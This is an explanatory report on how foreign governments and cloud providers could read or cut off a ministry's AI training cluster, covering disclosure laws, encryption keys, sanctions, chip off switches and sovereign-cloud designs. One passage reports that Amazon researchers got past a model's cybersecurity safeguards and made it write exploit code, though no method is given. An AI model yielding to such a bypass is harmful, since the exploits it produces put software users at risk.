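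In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had given Apple a notice demanding access to encrypted iCloud backups worldwide. Apple then withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users. The US intelligence chief said in August that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but in October the Financial Times reported a second notice, limited to British users' data. If the ministry's provider did business in Britain, it could receive such a notice. The notice probably wouldn't cover files that the ministry encrypted before uploading, because the provider didn't apply that encryption. This is less certain for files protected by an external key, since the provider's own service encrypts them.

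China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when security agencies collect data for national security or criminal investigations. Neither law gives providers a procedure like the American one for contesting an order in court. Lawyers disagree about how far these duties apply to Chinese companies' operations abroad, but a company with staff and assets in China would have strong reasons to comply.

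### When two laws conflict

Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a foreign court's order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty between the requesting country and the EU or a member state. In its brief to the US Supreme Court in the Microsoft case, the European Commission said that the GDPR made treaties the preferred route but also allowed some transfers for important reasons of public interest or for a company's compelling legitimate interests. The Commission expected courts to interpret these exceptions strictly.

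The EU Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, sets a similar rule for non-personal data. Cloud providers must take adequate technical, organisational and legal measures to prevent foreign governments from getting data held in the EU if that would conflict with EU or national law. If no treaty covers the order, a provider may comply only if the foreign legal system meets certain conditions, such as requiring orders to be specific and letting a court review objections. The provider must then hand over the minimum the order allows and tell the customer first, unless that would undermine a criminal investigation. The GDPR would protect the citizens' records, and the Data Act would protect the ministry's training software. A fine-tuned model could fall under either, depending on whether someone could extract personal data from it.

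If a US court rejects the provider's objections to a warrant for the records, it can hold the provider in contempt for refusing to comply. But complying risks a GDPR fine of up to 4% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, unless an exception applies. China's Data Security Law creates the same conflict by forbidding companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval.

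American investigators could avoid the conflict by asking country A for help under a treaty, though that is slower. The provider could also avoid it by having no way to read the records.

### Can customer-held keys defeat an order?

Providers and key-management companies often say that customers who hold their own keys are safe from foreign orders. The argument has four premises:

1. A provider can be made to produce only what it has or controls.
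2. Without the key, it has only ciphertext (encrypted data).
3. Plaintext (readable data) never appears where the provider can reach it.
4. The provider can't be made to change its software to capture plaintext.

The CLOUD Act's wording supports the first premise, but a government can also demand help under other laws. In 1977 the US Supreme Court held that the All Writs Act of 1789 allowed a court to make New York Telephone help the FBI install a device that recorded dialled numbers. FISA directives also require assistance. Still, no order can make a provider hand over a key it can't get. The ministry's key manager belongs to a foreign government, and the provider has no legal right to it and no power over its staff. The first premise therefore holds, unless the ministry has given the key to a partner company that is also subject to B's courts.

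Rogers points out that a provider could have to hand over a key held in its own key service, or use it to decrypt the data, even if the customer manages the key. In 2013 a US court ordered Lavabit, a small email service, to surrender the private keys that protected all its customers' connections, although the FBI was investigating only one customer. The owner shut the service down. An appeals court upheld the contempt ruling in 2014, mainly because the owner hadn't raised his legal objections in time, so the case didn't settle whether courts can compel a provider to surrender such keys.

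The second premise is much stronger with an external key, but a provider that can use a key on request doesn't need to possess it. Hemmings and colleagues cite a 1959 ruling that a bank controlled its foreign branch's records because its officers could have had them sent over for the bank's own purposes. By analogy, a court could require a provider that gets data keys from the ministry every day for storage to request one more for the court. Unlike the bank's branch, the ministry is free to refuse, but it would first have to recognise the request among thousands of similar ones that its key manager answers automatically. The premise is therefore safe only while the external key is disconnected.

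The third premise fails during training, because the GPUs have to work on readable records. The CLOUD Act may well cover only stored data, in which case capturing records from a running machine would require a different kind of order, such as a wiretap. That would protect the ministry only until the government obtained one. Confidential computing offers technical protection, and Microsoft relied on it when the French National Assembly questioned the company in May 2026. This protection is weakest against a provider that owns the building and can tamper with the servers.

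US courts haven't settled how far the government can force a company to help it get into a customer's device or system. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of a dead terrorist's iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after someone else unlocked the phone. Around the same time, another judge rejected a similar demand in a drug case. In 2003 an appeals court ruled that the FBI couldn't use a car's emergency call system to eavesdrop on the passengers because the tap stopped the system from working, so the court might have allowed a tap that customers didn't notice.

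The CLOUD Act doesn't settle the matter either. According to JD Supra, the Justice Department says the Act creates no new power to make providers decrypt data. Morrison Foerster's *The CLOUD Act One Year Later* explains that agreements under the Act must be "encryption neutral", meaning they neither require decryption nor stop governments from ordering it under other laws. Britain's technical capability notices can require a company to build in a means of access in advance, so the fourth premise is too strong there.

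Apple also argued that writing the software would be a heavy burden. A cloud provider would find that harder to argue, since it already installs updates on the host machines. With confidential computing, the ministry's key service could withhold the keys from altered software, but a court in B could try to order the chip maker to defeat that check. No such order is publicly known, and the chip maker would surely fight one.

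For the ministry, the result depends on where the data is when the order arrives:

| Data | What the provider could produce |
|---|---|
| Account details, login times and payment records | Readable records |
| Files under a root key in the provider's key service | Readable files |
| Files under a disconnected external key | Ciphertext |
| Files under an external key during training | Readable files, if the ministry's key manager answers the request |
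| Records in the memory of ordinary servers | Readable records, if the order can require live capture |
| Records in the memory of confidential machines | Nothing readable, unless someone exploits a flaw or tampers with the hardware |

Investigators who obtain only ciphertext under an order may still be able to decrypt it later. Suppose they get the encrypted files in February, while the ministry's root key is disconnected, and the ministry reconnects it in June to train again. The same data keys will then decrypt the investigators' copy, and a second order could capture those keys. To prevent this, the ministry would have to re-encrypt the files with new data keys after each run and destroy the old root key.

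### What Microsoft told the French Senate

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate committee investigating public procurement questioned two Microsoft France executives under oath. The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) names them as Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, technical director for the public sector. The committee asked them about data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, which heise's *Not sovereign* describes as the central purchasing body for schools, town halls and municipal administrations.

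PPC Land reports that the committee asked Carniaux to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without France's explicit agreement. He replied that he could not, but that such a transfer had never happened. ActuIA quotes Microsoft's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

Carniaux's testimony confirmed that keeping data in a French data centre doesn't place it beyond American law. Critics often quote only the first half of his answer. Carniaux didn't say that Microsoft had handed over any French public data, or that it could read encrypted files without the keys.

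The National Assembly returned to the subject on 13 May 2026, when Microsoft, AWS and Google testified under oath. The committee's chair, Philippe Latombe, said that Microsoft had dismissed an employee days after the Senate hearing. Microsoft France's president, Corine de Bilbao, replied that Carniaux's departure had nothing to do with the testimony.

### How often it happens

At the same hearing, the companies gave these accounts of what they had disclosed:

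- Microsoft said it had never disclosed data from European public administrations, and cited one case involving a private company in the previous three years.
- AWS said that no request had led it to give the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. Asked whether this included secret requests, its representative said yes.
- Google said American rules allowed it to report FISA requests only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 500, and that its French staff knew nothing more precise.

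Microsoft also said that it challenges every such request in court and that the chance of a disclosure was practically zero. The numbers may be low partly because Justice Department guidance from 2017 tells prosecutors to ask an organisation for its data directly, where practical, before going to its cloud provider.

Latombe was sceptical. He asked how a company can publish an exact count if some orders are secret, and why Congress keeps debating FISA if the laws produce almost nothing. The committee's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, repeatedly asked whether the companies would have to hand over data once a judge had rejected every appeal. Google said it complies with court orders. Microsoft and AWS gave no direct answer, which Chatelain took as a yes.

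Critics are more concerned with the legal power itself than with how often it has been used. A Sénat committee report treats the use of foreign cloud providers as a risk to data sovereignty because foreign laws apply to them. *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* (Anthony, 2026) describes a buyer's guide that graded 40 offerings from seven large cloud providers and found that none had an answer to the CLOUD Act.

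The published figures are good evidence that ordinary companies rarely lose data this way in criminal investigations, but much weaker evidence about intelligence requests, which outsiders can't check. A ministry is a more obvious intelligence target than most companies, and one successful order could expose the records of a whole population. It would be reasonable for the ministry to plan for this risk, even though an ordinary manufacturer could ignore it.

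### Support staff in a third country

A provider may have people in countries that the customer's contract doesn't mention. Anthony cites an example from Amit Eyal Govrin, lead analyst for the research firm behind the buyer's guide. A German customer uses AWS's Frankfurt region, but if the region fails, the alert may go to an engineer in Seattle or Hyderabad.

In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. The engineers had no direct access, so they gave instructions to "digital escorts", US-based workers with security clearances, who entered the commands. Many escorts lacked the technical skill to judge whether a command was harmful, though ProPublica reported no known theft. Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government and had additional safeguards. It stopped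 using China-based engineers for this work within days of the report, and in August the defence secretary announced an end to the practice and an investigation.

The escorts gave the Pentagon only nominal two-person control, because they often couldn't understand what the engineers were doing. The escorts' clearances addressed only their own loyalty. An engineer in China who received an order under the National Intelligence Law could have hidden a harmful command in a routine repair.

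The ministry has the same problem with the provider's engineers in country C. The government of C could order one of them to copy the records, and might forbid the engineer to tell the provider. Even a provider that fought every order from country B in court might then never learn of this order. A court in A could punish the provider afterwards but would have little power over the engineer.

The ministry could require in the contract that support staff have no permanent access and that an official in country A approve each session. Someone who understands the commands should enter them or watch them as they run, and the provider should keep a recording that the engineer can't alter. Before any repair that doesn't need the data, the ministry could also disconnect the external key and stop the training job so that no readable records remain in memory. For the remaining repairs, the provider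 could use staff in country A, though the ministry should ask how many of them can fix a 1,024-GPU cluster at night without help from colleagues abroad.

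## Orders to cut off service

The government of country B may want the ministry to lose the use of the cluster, for example as part of sanctions on country A, rather than to obtain the citizens' records. It could do this through *compelled suspension*, a legal order to stop providing a service. Like a disclosure order, it is addressed to the provider, but the ministry's defences against disclosure are little help against it. Encryption keeps the records secret even if the provider shuts the cluster down, but it can't prevent the shutdown.

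External keys can make a suspension worse. The ones that AWS and Google support work only together with the provider's own key, so even a backup in the ministry's building would become unreadable as soon as the provider stopped answering requests. The ministry should therefore keep another copy that it has encrypted with a key only it uses.

### How a provider can stop a cluster

A provider can shut down the servers, but it has several less direct means:

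- *Disabled accounts.* The provider suspends the ministry's account, and every login and program that depends on it stops working.
- *Certificates.* The provider replaces the cluster's certificate authority, which cancels all existing certificates, or simply stops renewing them.
- *Unavailable services.* The key service stops unwrapping data keys, or the attestation service stops confirming that GPUs are genuine.
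- *Lapsed licences.* Some software borrows its licence from a server for a fixed time and loses features if it can't renew.
- *Withheld updates and repairs.* The cluster keeps running, but with known flaws and a growing number of broken parts.

Most orders to cut off service require the provider only to stop doing something. A sanctions rule that bars companies from supplying a service can therefore cut off a customer without anyone ordering a shutdown.

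### How long the ministry's cluster would last

If the provider suspended the whole account, the ministry would lose the cluster within minutes. Suppose instead that it left the machines running and withdrew one kind of support. With common default settings, the training job would be affected as follows:

| What the provider withdraws | Default lifetime | Effect on the training job |
|---|---|---|
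| Control plane | Job tokens last 1 hour | Loses storage after 12 minutes to 2 hours |
| Temporary cloud credentials | 1 hour | Loses storage within 1 hour |
| Key service | None | Can't open new files, but data keys already in memory still work |
| NVIDIA's revocation answers | 24 hours in NVIDIA's sample response | Keeps running, but may not be able to restart after a day |
| Licences for virtual GPUs | 24 hours | Slows down after about a day, if the cluster uses virtual GPUs |
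| New server certificates | 1 year | Loses servers after 36 days to a year |
| Updates | None | Keeps running, with more unfixed flaws each month |

The first row depends on when the cut-off comes. Kubernetes replaces a job's token after 80% of its lifetime, or 48 minutes, so the current token has between 12 and 60 minutes left. Until it expires, the job can exchange it for a cloud credential that lasts another hour. Kubernetes likewise renews server certificates when 10% to 30% of their lifetime remains, so a one-year certificate has at least 36 days left.

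Containers that are already running can keep running without the control plane, but they need it to restart after a fault. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, unexpected faults interrupted the job 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per GPU, the ministry's 1,024 GPUs would run for about two days between faults.

If the provider withdrew the control plane at 6 p.m., the job would lose the ability to save checkpoints by 8 p.m. at the latest. The GPUs might keep computing into the night, but at the next fault they would lose all work done since the last checkpoint. In the morning, officials could still log in to the ministry's own identity provider and read its key manager's logs, but they could not start a job or open a stored file.

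A four-terabyte checkpoint takes about 53 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, so two hours is enough to save one if someone is ready. Copying it every night would be safer, because a suspended account would leave no time to make a copy.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

A US order in June 2026 showed how little warning there can be before a service is cut off. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its newest AI model. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

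Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the letter as an order to suspend access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It did so by midnight, according to *The Fable Fiasco*, a critical commentary from the think tank R Street Institute. Anthropic's older models kept working, so customers could switch to them if their software allowed it.

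The letter was formally a licence requirement. It was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for it: a power to set interim controls on emerging technology, and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The second rule applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country.

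Amazon had prompted the government's action. Its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made the model find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. According to press reports collected in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), Amazon's chief executive called the treasury secretary about this.

The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that it made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit. Commerce's own AI testing centre later agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong, which favours Anthropic's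 account, although the centre's tests included improvements Anthropic made after the order.

Access returned in two stages. On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the permission included their foreign employees. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

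In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). It also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but refuses more harmless requests. Commerce can reimpose the controls. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing the government over the order, points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the government set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

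### Whether using a model from abroad is an export

That customer, Legion LegalTech, has employees in Canada. It sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, so no court has ruled on whether the order was lawful.

The main legal question was whether a foreigner who uses a model over the internet receives an export. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked that power.

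Commerce could reply that a user who collects enough answers can train a copy of the model, so access gives the technology away. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. When a company gives a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program, the rules don't count that as an export, even though a skilled person could partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein is more open to the government's case, since some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contained what someone needs to build a cyber weapon. But that would more easily justify controls on those answers than a ban on all use.

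This question matters to the ministry even if it never uses Anthropic's models. The provider runs the control plane remotely, using staff and software in country B. If B's law treated remote service as an export, an official in B could require a licence for that service by sending a letter to one company. The ministry could not rely on a legal challenge, because the American order ended before a court ruled on it.

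If the ministry fine-tunes a model whose weights it has downloaded, nobody can withdraw the model by closing an online service. *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that American companies offer such models to governments worried about "kill switches", though it says those worries may be exaggerated.

### What better identity checks would have changed

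If Anthropic had known every user's nationality, it could have kept the models available to Americans. Establishing their nationality would have required much more than a question at sign-up. The R Street Institute notes that users can disguise their location with a virtual private network (VPN), and that an American could forward the model's answers to anyone.

Compliance is harder still for business customers, because a company may build the model into an internal tool that thousands of employees use through one account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that compliance would have to cover these indirect requests as well as logins. Each request would need a token with reliable information about the person making it, and Anthropic would have to trust the customer's identity provider to supply that information.

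Ordinary identity documents don't reliably show whether the export rules count someone as foreign, either. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check that the company already uses in some cases, which requires a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. The check accepts driving licences, which usually don't show citizenship. A passport isn't enough because the export rules don't count permanent US residents as foreign, whatever passport they hold. If Anthropic checked 100 million people and classified 99.9% of them correctly, it would still get 100,000 wrong, and the order made no allowance for mistakes.

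The loss of privacy would be serious. An outside company, Persona, collects and keeps the IDs and selfies for Anthropic, which can view them when necessary and may have to disclose them under a legal order. Nationality records would give governments another reason to issue such orders. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that a security incident left about 2,500 files connected with Persona accessible, though it is unclear how sensitive they were. Anthropic published the policy behind these checks on 8 June, four days before the order, and one of its engineers said the policy had nothing to do with Fable or Mythos.

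A less intrusive system would have a trusted body check each person's documents once and issue a signed statement that the person is permitted to use the model. Anthropic would see only the statement, which would not include a name or nationality. But the body would still have to examine the documents and might keep them, so users would have to trust it.

Commerce's partial release on 26 June required none of this because it granted access by organisation. Anthropic already knew which organisations it was supplying, and their foreign employees could use Mythos 5 too.

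Better nationality checks would not protect the ministry, because its officials would be among the people cut off. The checks might even make a suspension last longer. The June order also shut out American customers, and Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could damage confidence in the US AI industry. A ban that affected only foreigners would have hurt the government less at home.

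### Three Microsoft customers in 2025

A government's order isn't the only reason a provider may cut off a customer. Microsoft was involved in three very different cases in 2025:

| | ICC prosecutor | Nayara Energy | Israeli military unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Microsoft or the court (disputed) | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Rule | US sanctions on one person | EU sanctions on the company | Microsoft's terms of service |
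| What stopped | One official's email account | Email, Teams and other office services | Some cloud storage and AI services |
| Main dispute | Who disconnected the account | Whether EU law required it | Whether it came too late to matter |

On 6 February 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that led to sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. In May, ICC staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss email provider (Quell, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, 2025). Microsoft (2025) said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process "that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official" and had never suspended its services to the ICC.

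Both accounts can be true, since the court was the customer and Khan was only one of its users, but they don't establish who made the decision. A Microsoft witness later told British MPs that the court, not Microsoft, had made it. According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, the company then apologised for an inaccuracy and asked Parliament to correct the record, but maintained that the ICC decides which of its users have access.

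On 18 July 2025 the EU added Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian company Rosneft owns 49.13%, to its Russia sanctions list. The listing forbids EU companies to provide Nayara with "economic resources", which include services under the European Commission's guidance (Christakis, 2025, *When Governments Pull the Plug*). There is no public evidence that the EU told Microsoft to do anything. Microsoft probably stopped its services to Nayara as a precaution, because some of its staff and systems are in the EU.

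Nayara sued Microsoft in Delhi, complaining that it had been cut off from its own data even though Nayara had paid for its licences, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). Microsoft restored the services two days after the court issued it notice and before the hearing, WorldECR (2025) reported. Microsoft was also talking to the EU, so it is hard to know how much the lawsuit contributed. Nayara cut refinery production during the same period, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes that to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

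Other companies have suspended services first and sought permission afterwards. Christakis gives the example of Adobe, which announced in 2019 that it would close its customers' accounts in Venezuela because of US sanctions, and within weeks obtained a US licence to continue service. Amsterdam Trade Bank went bankrupt in 2022 while still solvent, after US and British sanctions on its Russian parent led banks to block its accounts and many of its technology suppliers to withdraw.

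Microsoft carried out the third suspension without a government order. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli news outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of a huge number of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

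Smith said Microsoft had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. An external key would therefore not have prevented the investigation, because a provider can see how much storage a customer uses and which services it pays for. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out within days of the August article. The unit had about seven weeks between the article and the suspension, whereas Anthropic's customers had a few hours.

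### Promises to resist

In April 2025 Microsoft promised to contest in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to include this promise in its contracts with European governments. Amazon and Google responded to the same fears mainly by offering separate European services designed to keep running if they lose contact with the rest of the company.

Microsoft's promise is useful because a customer may have no standing to challenge an order addressed to its provider. But filing a lawsuit doesn't normally suspend an order. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the June directive and still complied with it the same evening. Litigation might shorten a months-long suspension, but the ministry's training job would lose its storage within two hours. The promise also wouldn't clearly cover a case like Nayara's, in which a provider acts on its own reading of a general rule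 and there is no order to contest.

In February 2026, British MPs asked Microsoft about the country's dependence on American technology. Its representative replied that "the infrastructure we build in the UK is not on wheels", according to the transcript in the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). The infrastructure would stay in the UK, but it would be of little use to a customer whose account no longer worked.

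The ministry can improve its position through the contract. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) reports that most agreements with AI providers let the provider suspend service to comply with regulations. The ministry could ask the provider to give notice of any threatened order, apply at once for a licence to continue, and leave the storage readable for 30 days after it stops other services. It could also insist that courts in country A hear urgent disputes. These terms would not let the provider break the law of country B, but they would matter when the provider had a choice, as Microsoft probably did with Nayara.

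### Off switches in chips

A provider can suspend only the services it runs, but a switch inside the chip could also stop a GPU that a ministry owned and ran in its own building.

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA and asked it to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a GPU designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American proposals for tracking chips and claims that NVIDIA already had the technology to locate them and shut them down remotely. It published no technical evidence of such a function.

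NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, denied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that the company's GPUs have kill switches, and wrote that they should not have them. Outsiders can't fully confirm this because much of the firmware is secret. Even without a hidden switch, NVIDIA could sign firmware that disables a GPU, although an owner who controls the server could refuse to install it.

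In December 2025 NVIDIA said it had developed software that lets data centre operators monitor their GPUs, including where they are. Installing it is optional, and NVIDIA says that it can only read information and can't control the GPU. This kind of software can estimate a chip's location from the time it takes to reply:

1. A server at a known location sends the GPU a random number.
2. The GPU signs the number with a private key that only it has, and sends it back.
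3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the GPU is within 400 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the GPU seem farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner. To fake a nearby location, the smuggler would have to extract the GPU's private key and use it on a machine near the server. The method is imprecise, because a circle 800 kilometres across often includes more than one country.

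The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in both houses of the US Congress in May 2025, would make location verification compulsory. In its original form, exported advanced chips would need it within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and exporters would have to report chips found in the wrong place. The bill also required officials to study further security measures, but it did not require an off switch.

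Location checks and an off switch are separate ideas, although one could lead to the other. The US government can use location software to learn that a chip has moved or stopped replying, but not to disable the chip. Supporters of an off switch want that ability because inspectors can't visit every data centre, and a chip that smugglers knew would stop working would be worth much less to them. Some also hope that an off switch could help countries verify a treaty on AI, since each could check that the others' chips were running only within agreed limits.

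Opponents reply that the switch would be a weakness in every legitimate customer's machine. Someone who stole the signing key could disable GPUs around the world, and Microsoft's experience in 2023 shows that even a very large company can lose a signing key without finding out how. Reber compared the idea to the Clipper chip, a US encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in government access. Researchers found flaws in it, and few people wanted to use it. Foreign customers might also buy other chips. Requiring several keys would reduce the risk of theft, but the commercial objection would remain, because customers would worry about the legitimate keyholders as well as thieves.

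The risk a switch would pose to the ministry depends on its design. A chip that waits for a signed "off" command cannot be shut off remotely while it is disconnected. If a chip needs a signed licence every 30 days and the issuer refuses to renew it, the chip would stop after 15 days on average, even in a disconnected cluster. The licence design is harder for smugglers to evade, and for the same reason it gives the issuer more power over honest customers.

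The chip maker would be the obvious holder of the key, but it is in country B and would have to obey B's courts. A government agency in B that held the key could use it without ordering anyone to cooperate. Splitting the key among five holders, any three of whom could renew the licence, would help only if at least three were outside B's control. The US government would be unlikely to accept that arrangement for a system meant to enforce its export rules.

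The ministry could look for a supplier in another country, but that country may have export controls too. On 16 October 2026, China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, which is almost the reverse of the American directive in June. It exempts technology that is already public, but CNAS still sees it as a possible move away from China's long support for models with downloadable weights. If the final rules cover the technology for running a cluster, a ministry with a Chinese-built system might have to wait for Beijing's permission before its supplier could upgrade the system.

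## Sovereign clouds and self-run clusters compared

Cloud companies now sell *sovereign clouds* to customers like the ministry, who want modern GPUs but worry about depending on country B. The name covers very different arrangements. Some would keep the ministry's cluster running through a dispute with country B, while in others the provider mostly promises that the ministry's data will stay in country A.

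### Residency and sovereignty

*Data residency* means keeping data, and the machines that process it, in a particular country. *Sovereignty* means control that survives a dispute with a supplier or a foreign state. The ministry has residency because all 128 of its servers are in country A. It has sovereignty only to the extent that it could still grant users access, decrypt data and change software if the provider or the government of B turned against it.

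A customer can check residency by finding out where the data center is, but sovereignty is harder to check. SKEMA Publika (2026), a think tank at a French business school, points out that the dependence often lies in the layers that orchestrate, administer and secure a system, where the customer doesn't notice it. For example, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud*, some services in Amazon's ordinary cloud, including the one that manages identities, are located only in the United States. A customer could keep every record in Frankfurt and still be unable to change anyone's permissions while the American service was down.

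Stark and Wilkie list four things a customer can lose: the authority to set policy, the ability to operate and repair the system, access to the logs, and control over keys and certificates. The ministry could lose all four even if all its records stayed in country A.

### Three types of sovereign cloud

In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) sort the products of Microsoft, Google and Amazon into three types. They work at Stanford University's AI policy and research institute, HAI, which has received money from all three companies.

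- *Provider-operated clouds with added controls.* The provider owns and runs everything, and adds such things as limits on where data goes and keys that the customer manages.
- *Partner-operated clouds.* A local company runs the cloud with the foreign provider's technology.
- *Disconnected clouds.* The provider's software runs in a closed site with no link to the provider's other systems, and sometimes with no internet connection at all.

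A self-run cluster on the customer's own machines is a fourth possibility.

Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud belongs to the first type. Microsoft runs it in its own data centres, on the same infrastructure as the rest of Azure, with additions that include a feature called Data Guardian. According to Microsoft's November 2025 description, when one of its engineers outside the EU connects to a system that holds European data, the connection goes through the EU, where an operator can watch the session and stop it. A tamper-evident log records the session. This resembles the Pentagon's "digital escorts" with better records, and it has the same weakness, because an operator who doesn't understand a command won't know to stop it.

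The AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026, is harder to classify. Meinhardt and colleagues count it with the partner-operated clouds, although it has no partner. Amazon owns it through four German companies. According to AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, these are a parent company and three subsidiaries, one that employs the operating staff, one that owns the infrastructure, and one that holds the certificates. The staff live and work in the EU, and AWS is gradually moving to a staff made up only of EU citizens. The cloud has its own identity system and root certificate authority, so an ordinary AWS account doesn't work there. AWS's *Design approach*, written before the launch, says that AWS's global teams continue to develop the services.

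S3NS, in France, is a partner-operated cloud built on Google's technology. According to Thales' *S3NS announces SecNumCloud qualification for PREMI3NS, its trusted cloud offering*, the French defence and technology group Thales fully controls the company, and only S3NS employees run the service. Google supplies the software. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* describes how S3NS handles Google's updates:

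1. S3NS intercepts each update and sends it to a separate "quarantine" cloud that contains no customer data.
2. Automated tools take the program apart and check it against a series of security criteria.
3. The tools compare the behaviour of the new version with that of the old one.
4. S3NS decides whether to install the update in the cloud that customers use.

About five million components go through this process each year, or roughly 13,700 a day. S3NS has nearly 200 employees, so people can't be reading most of the changes. S3NS can also see the source code, which helps its auditors, but a backdoor that stays inactive during testing could still get through. The one in SolarWinds' Orion software stayed dormant for up to two weeks.

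Bleu is a similar company for Microsoft's services. Orange Business names its owners as the French companies Capgemini and Orange.

Google Distributed Cloud can run fully disconnected. The customer, Google or another company can operate it, and in Malaysia a local firm, DNeX, does so. Microsoft's equivalent, Azure Local, can now run with its whole control plane on the customer's premises.

DHinfra.at, the Austrian university cluster, is a small example of a self-run cluster. NVIDIA sells larger buyers "AI factories", which are complete designs that a national telecoms company or another local operator can run. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 25 countries with such projects by June 2026, including Ecuador, Armenia and Vietnam.

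### Who holds which power

| | Microsoft Sovereign Public Cloud | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | S3NS | Google Distributed Cloud, disconnected | Self-run cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the cloud's identity system | Microsoft | Amazon's German companies | S3NS | Operator on site | Customer |
| Usual place of root keys | Microsoft's HSMs | AWS's HSMs in Germany | S3NS's systems in France | Equipment on site | Customer's HSMs |
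| Writes the provider's updates | Microsoft | AWS's global teams | Google | Google | Open-source projects and vendors |
| Installs them | Microsoft | AWS staff in the EU | S3NS, after testing | Operator on site | Customer |
| Employs the administrators | Microsoft | Amazon's German companies | S3NS | Customer, Google or a partner | Customer |
| Owner of the operator | Microsoft's shareholders | Amazon | Thales | Depends on the operator | Customer |
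| GPUs | Those in Azure's European regions | NVIDIA L4 | NVIDIA H100 | Hopper or Blackwell servers | Whatever the customer can buy |

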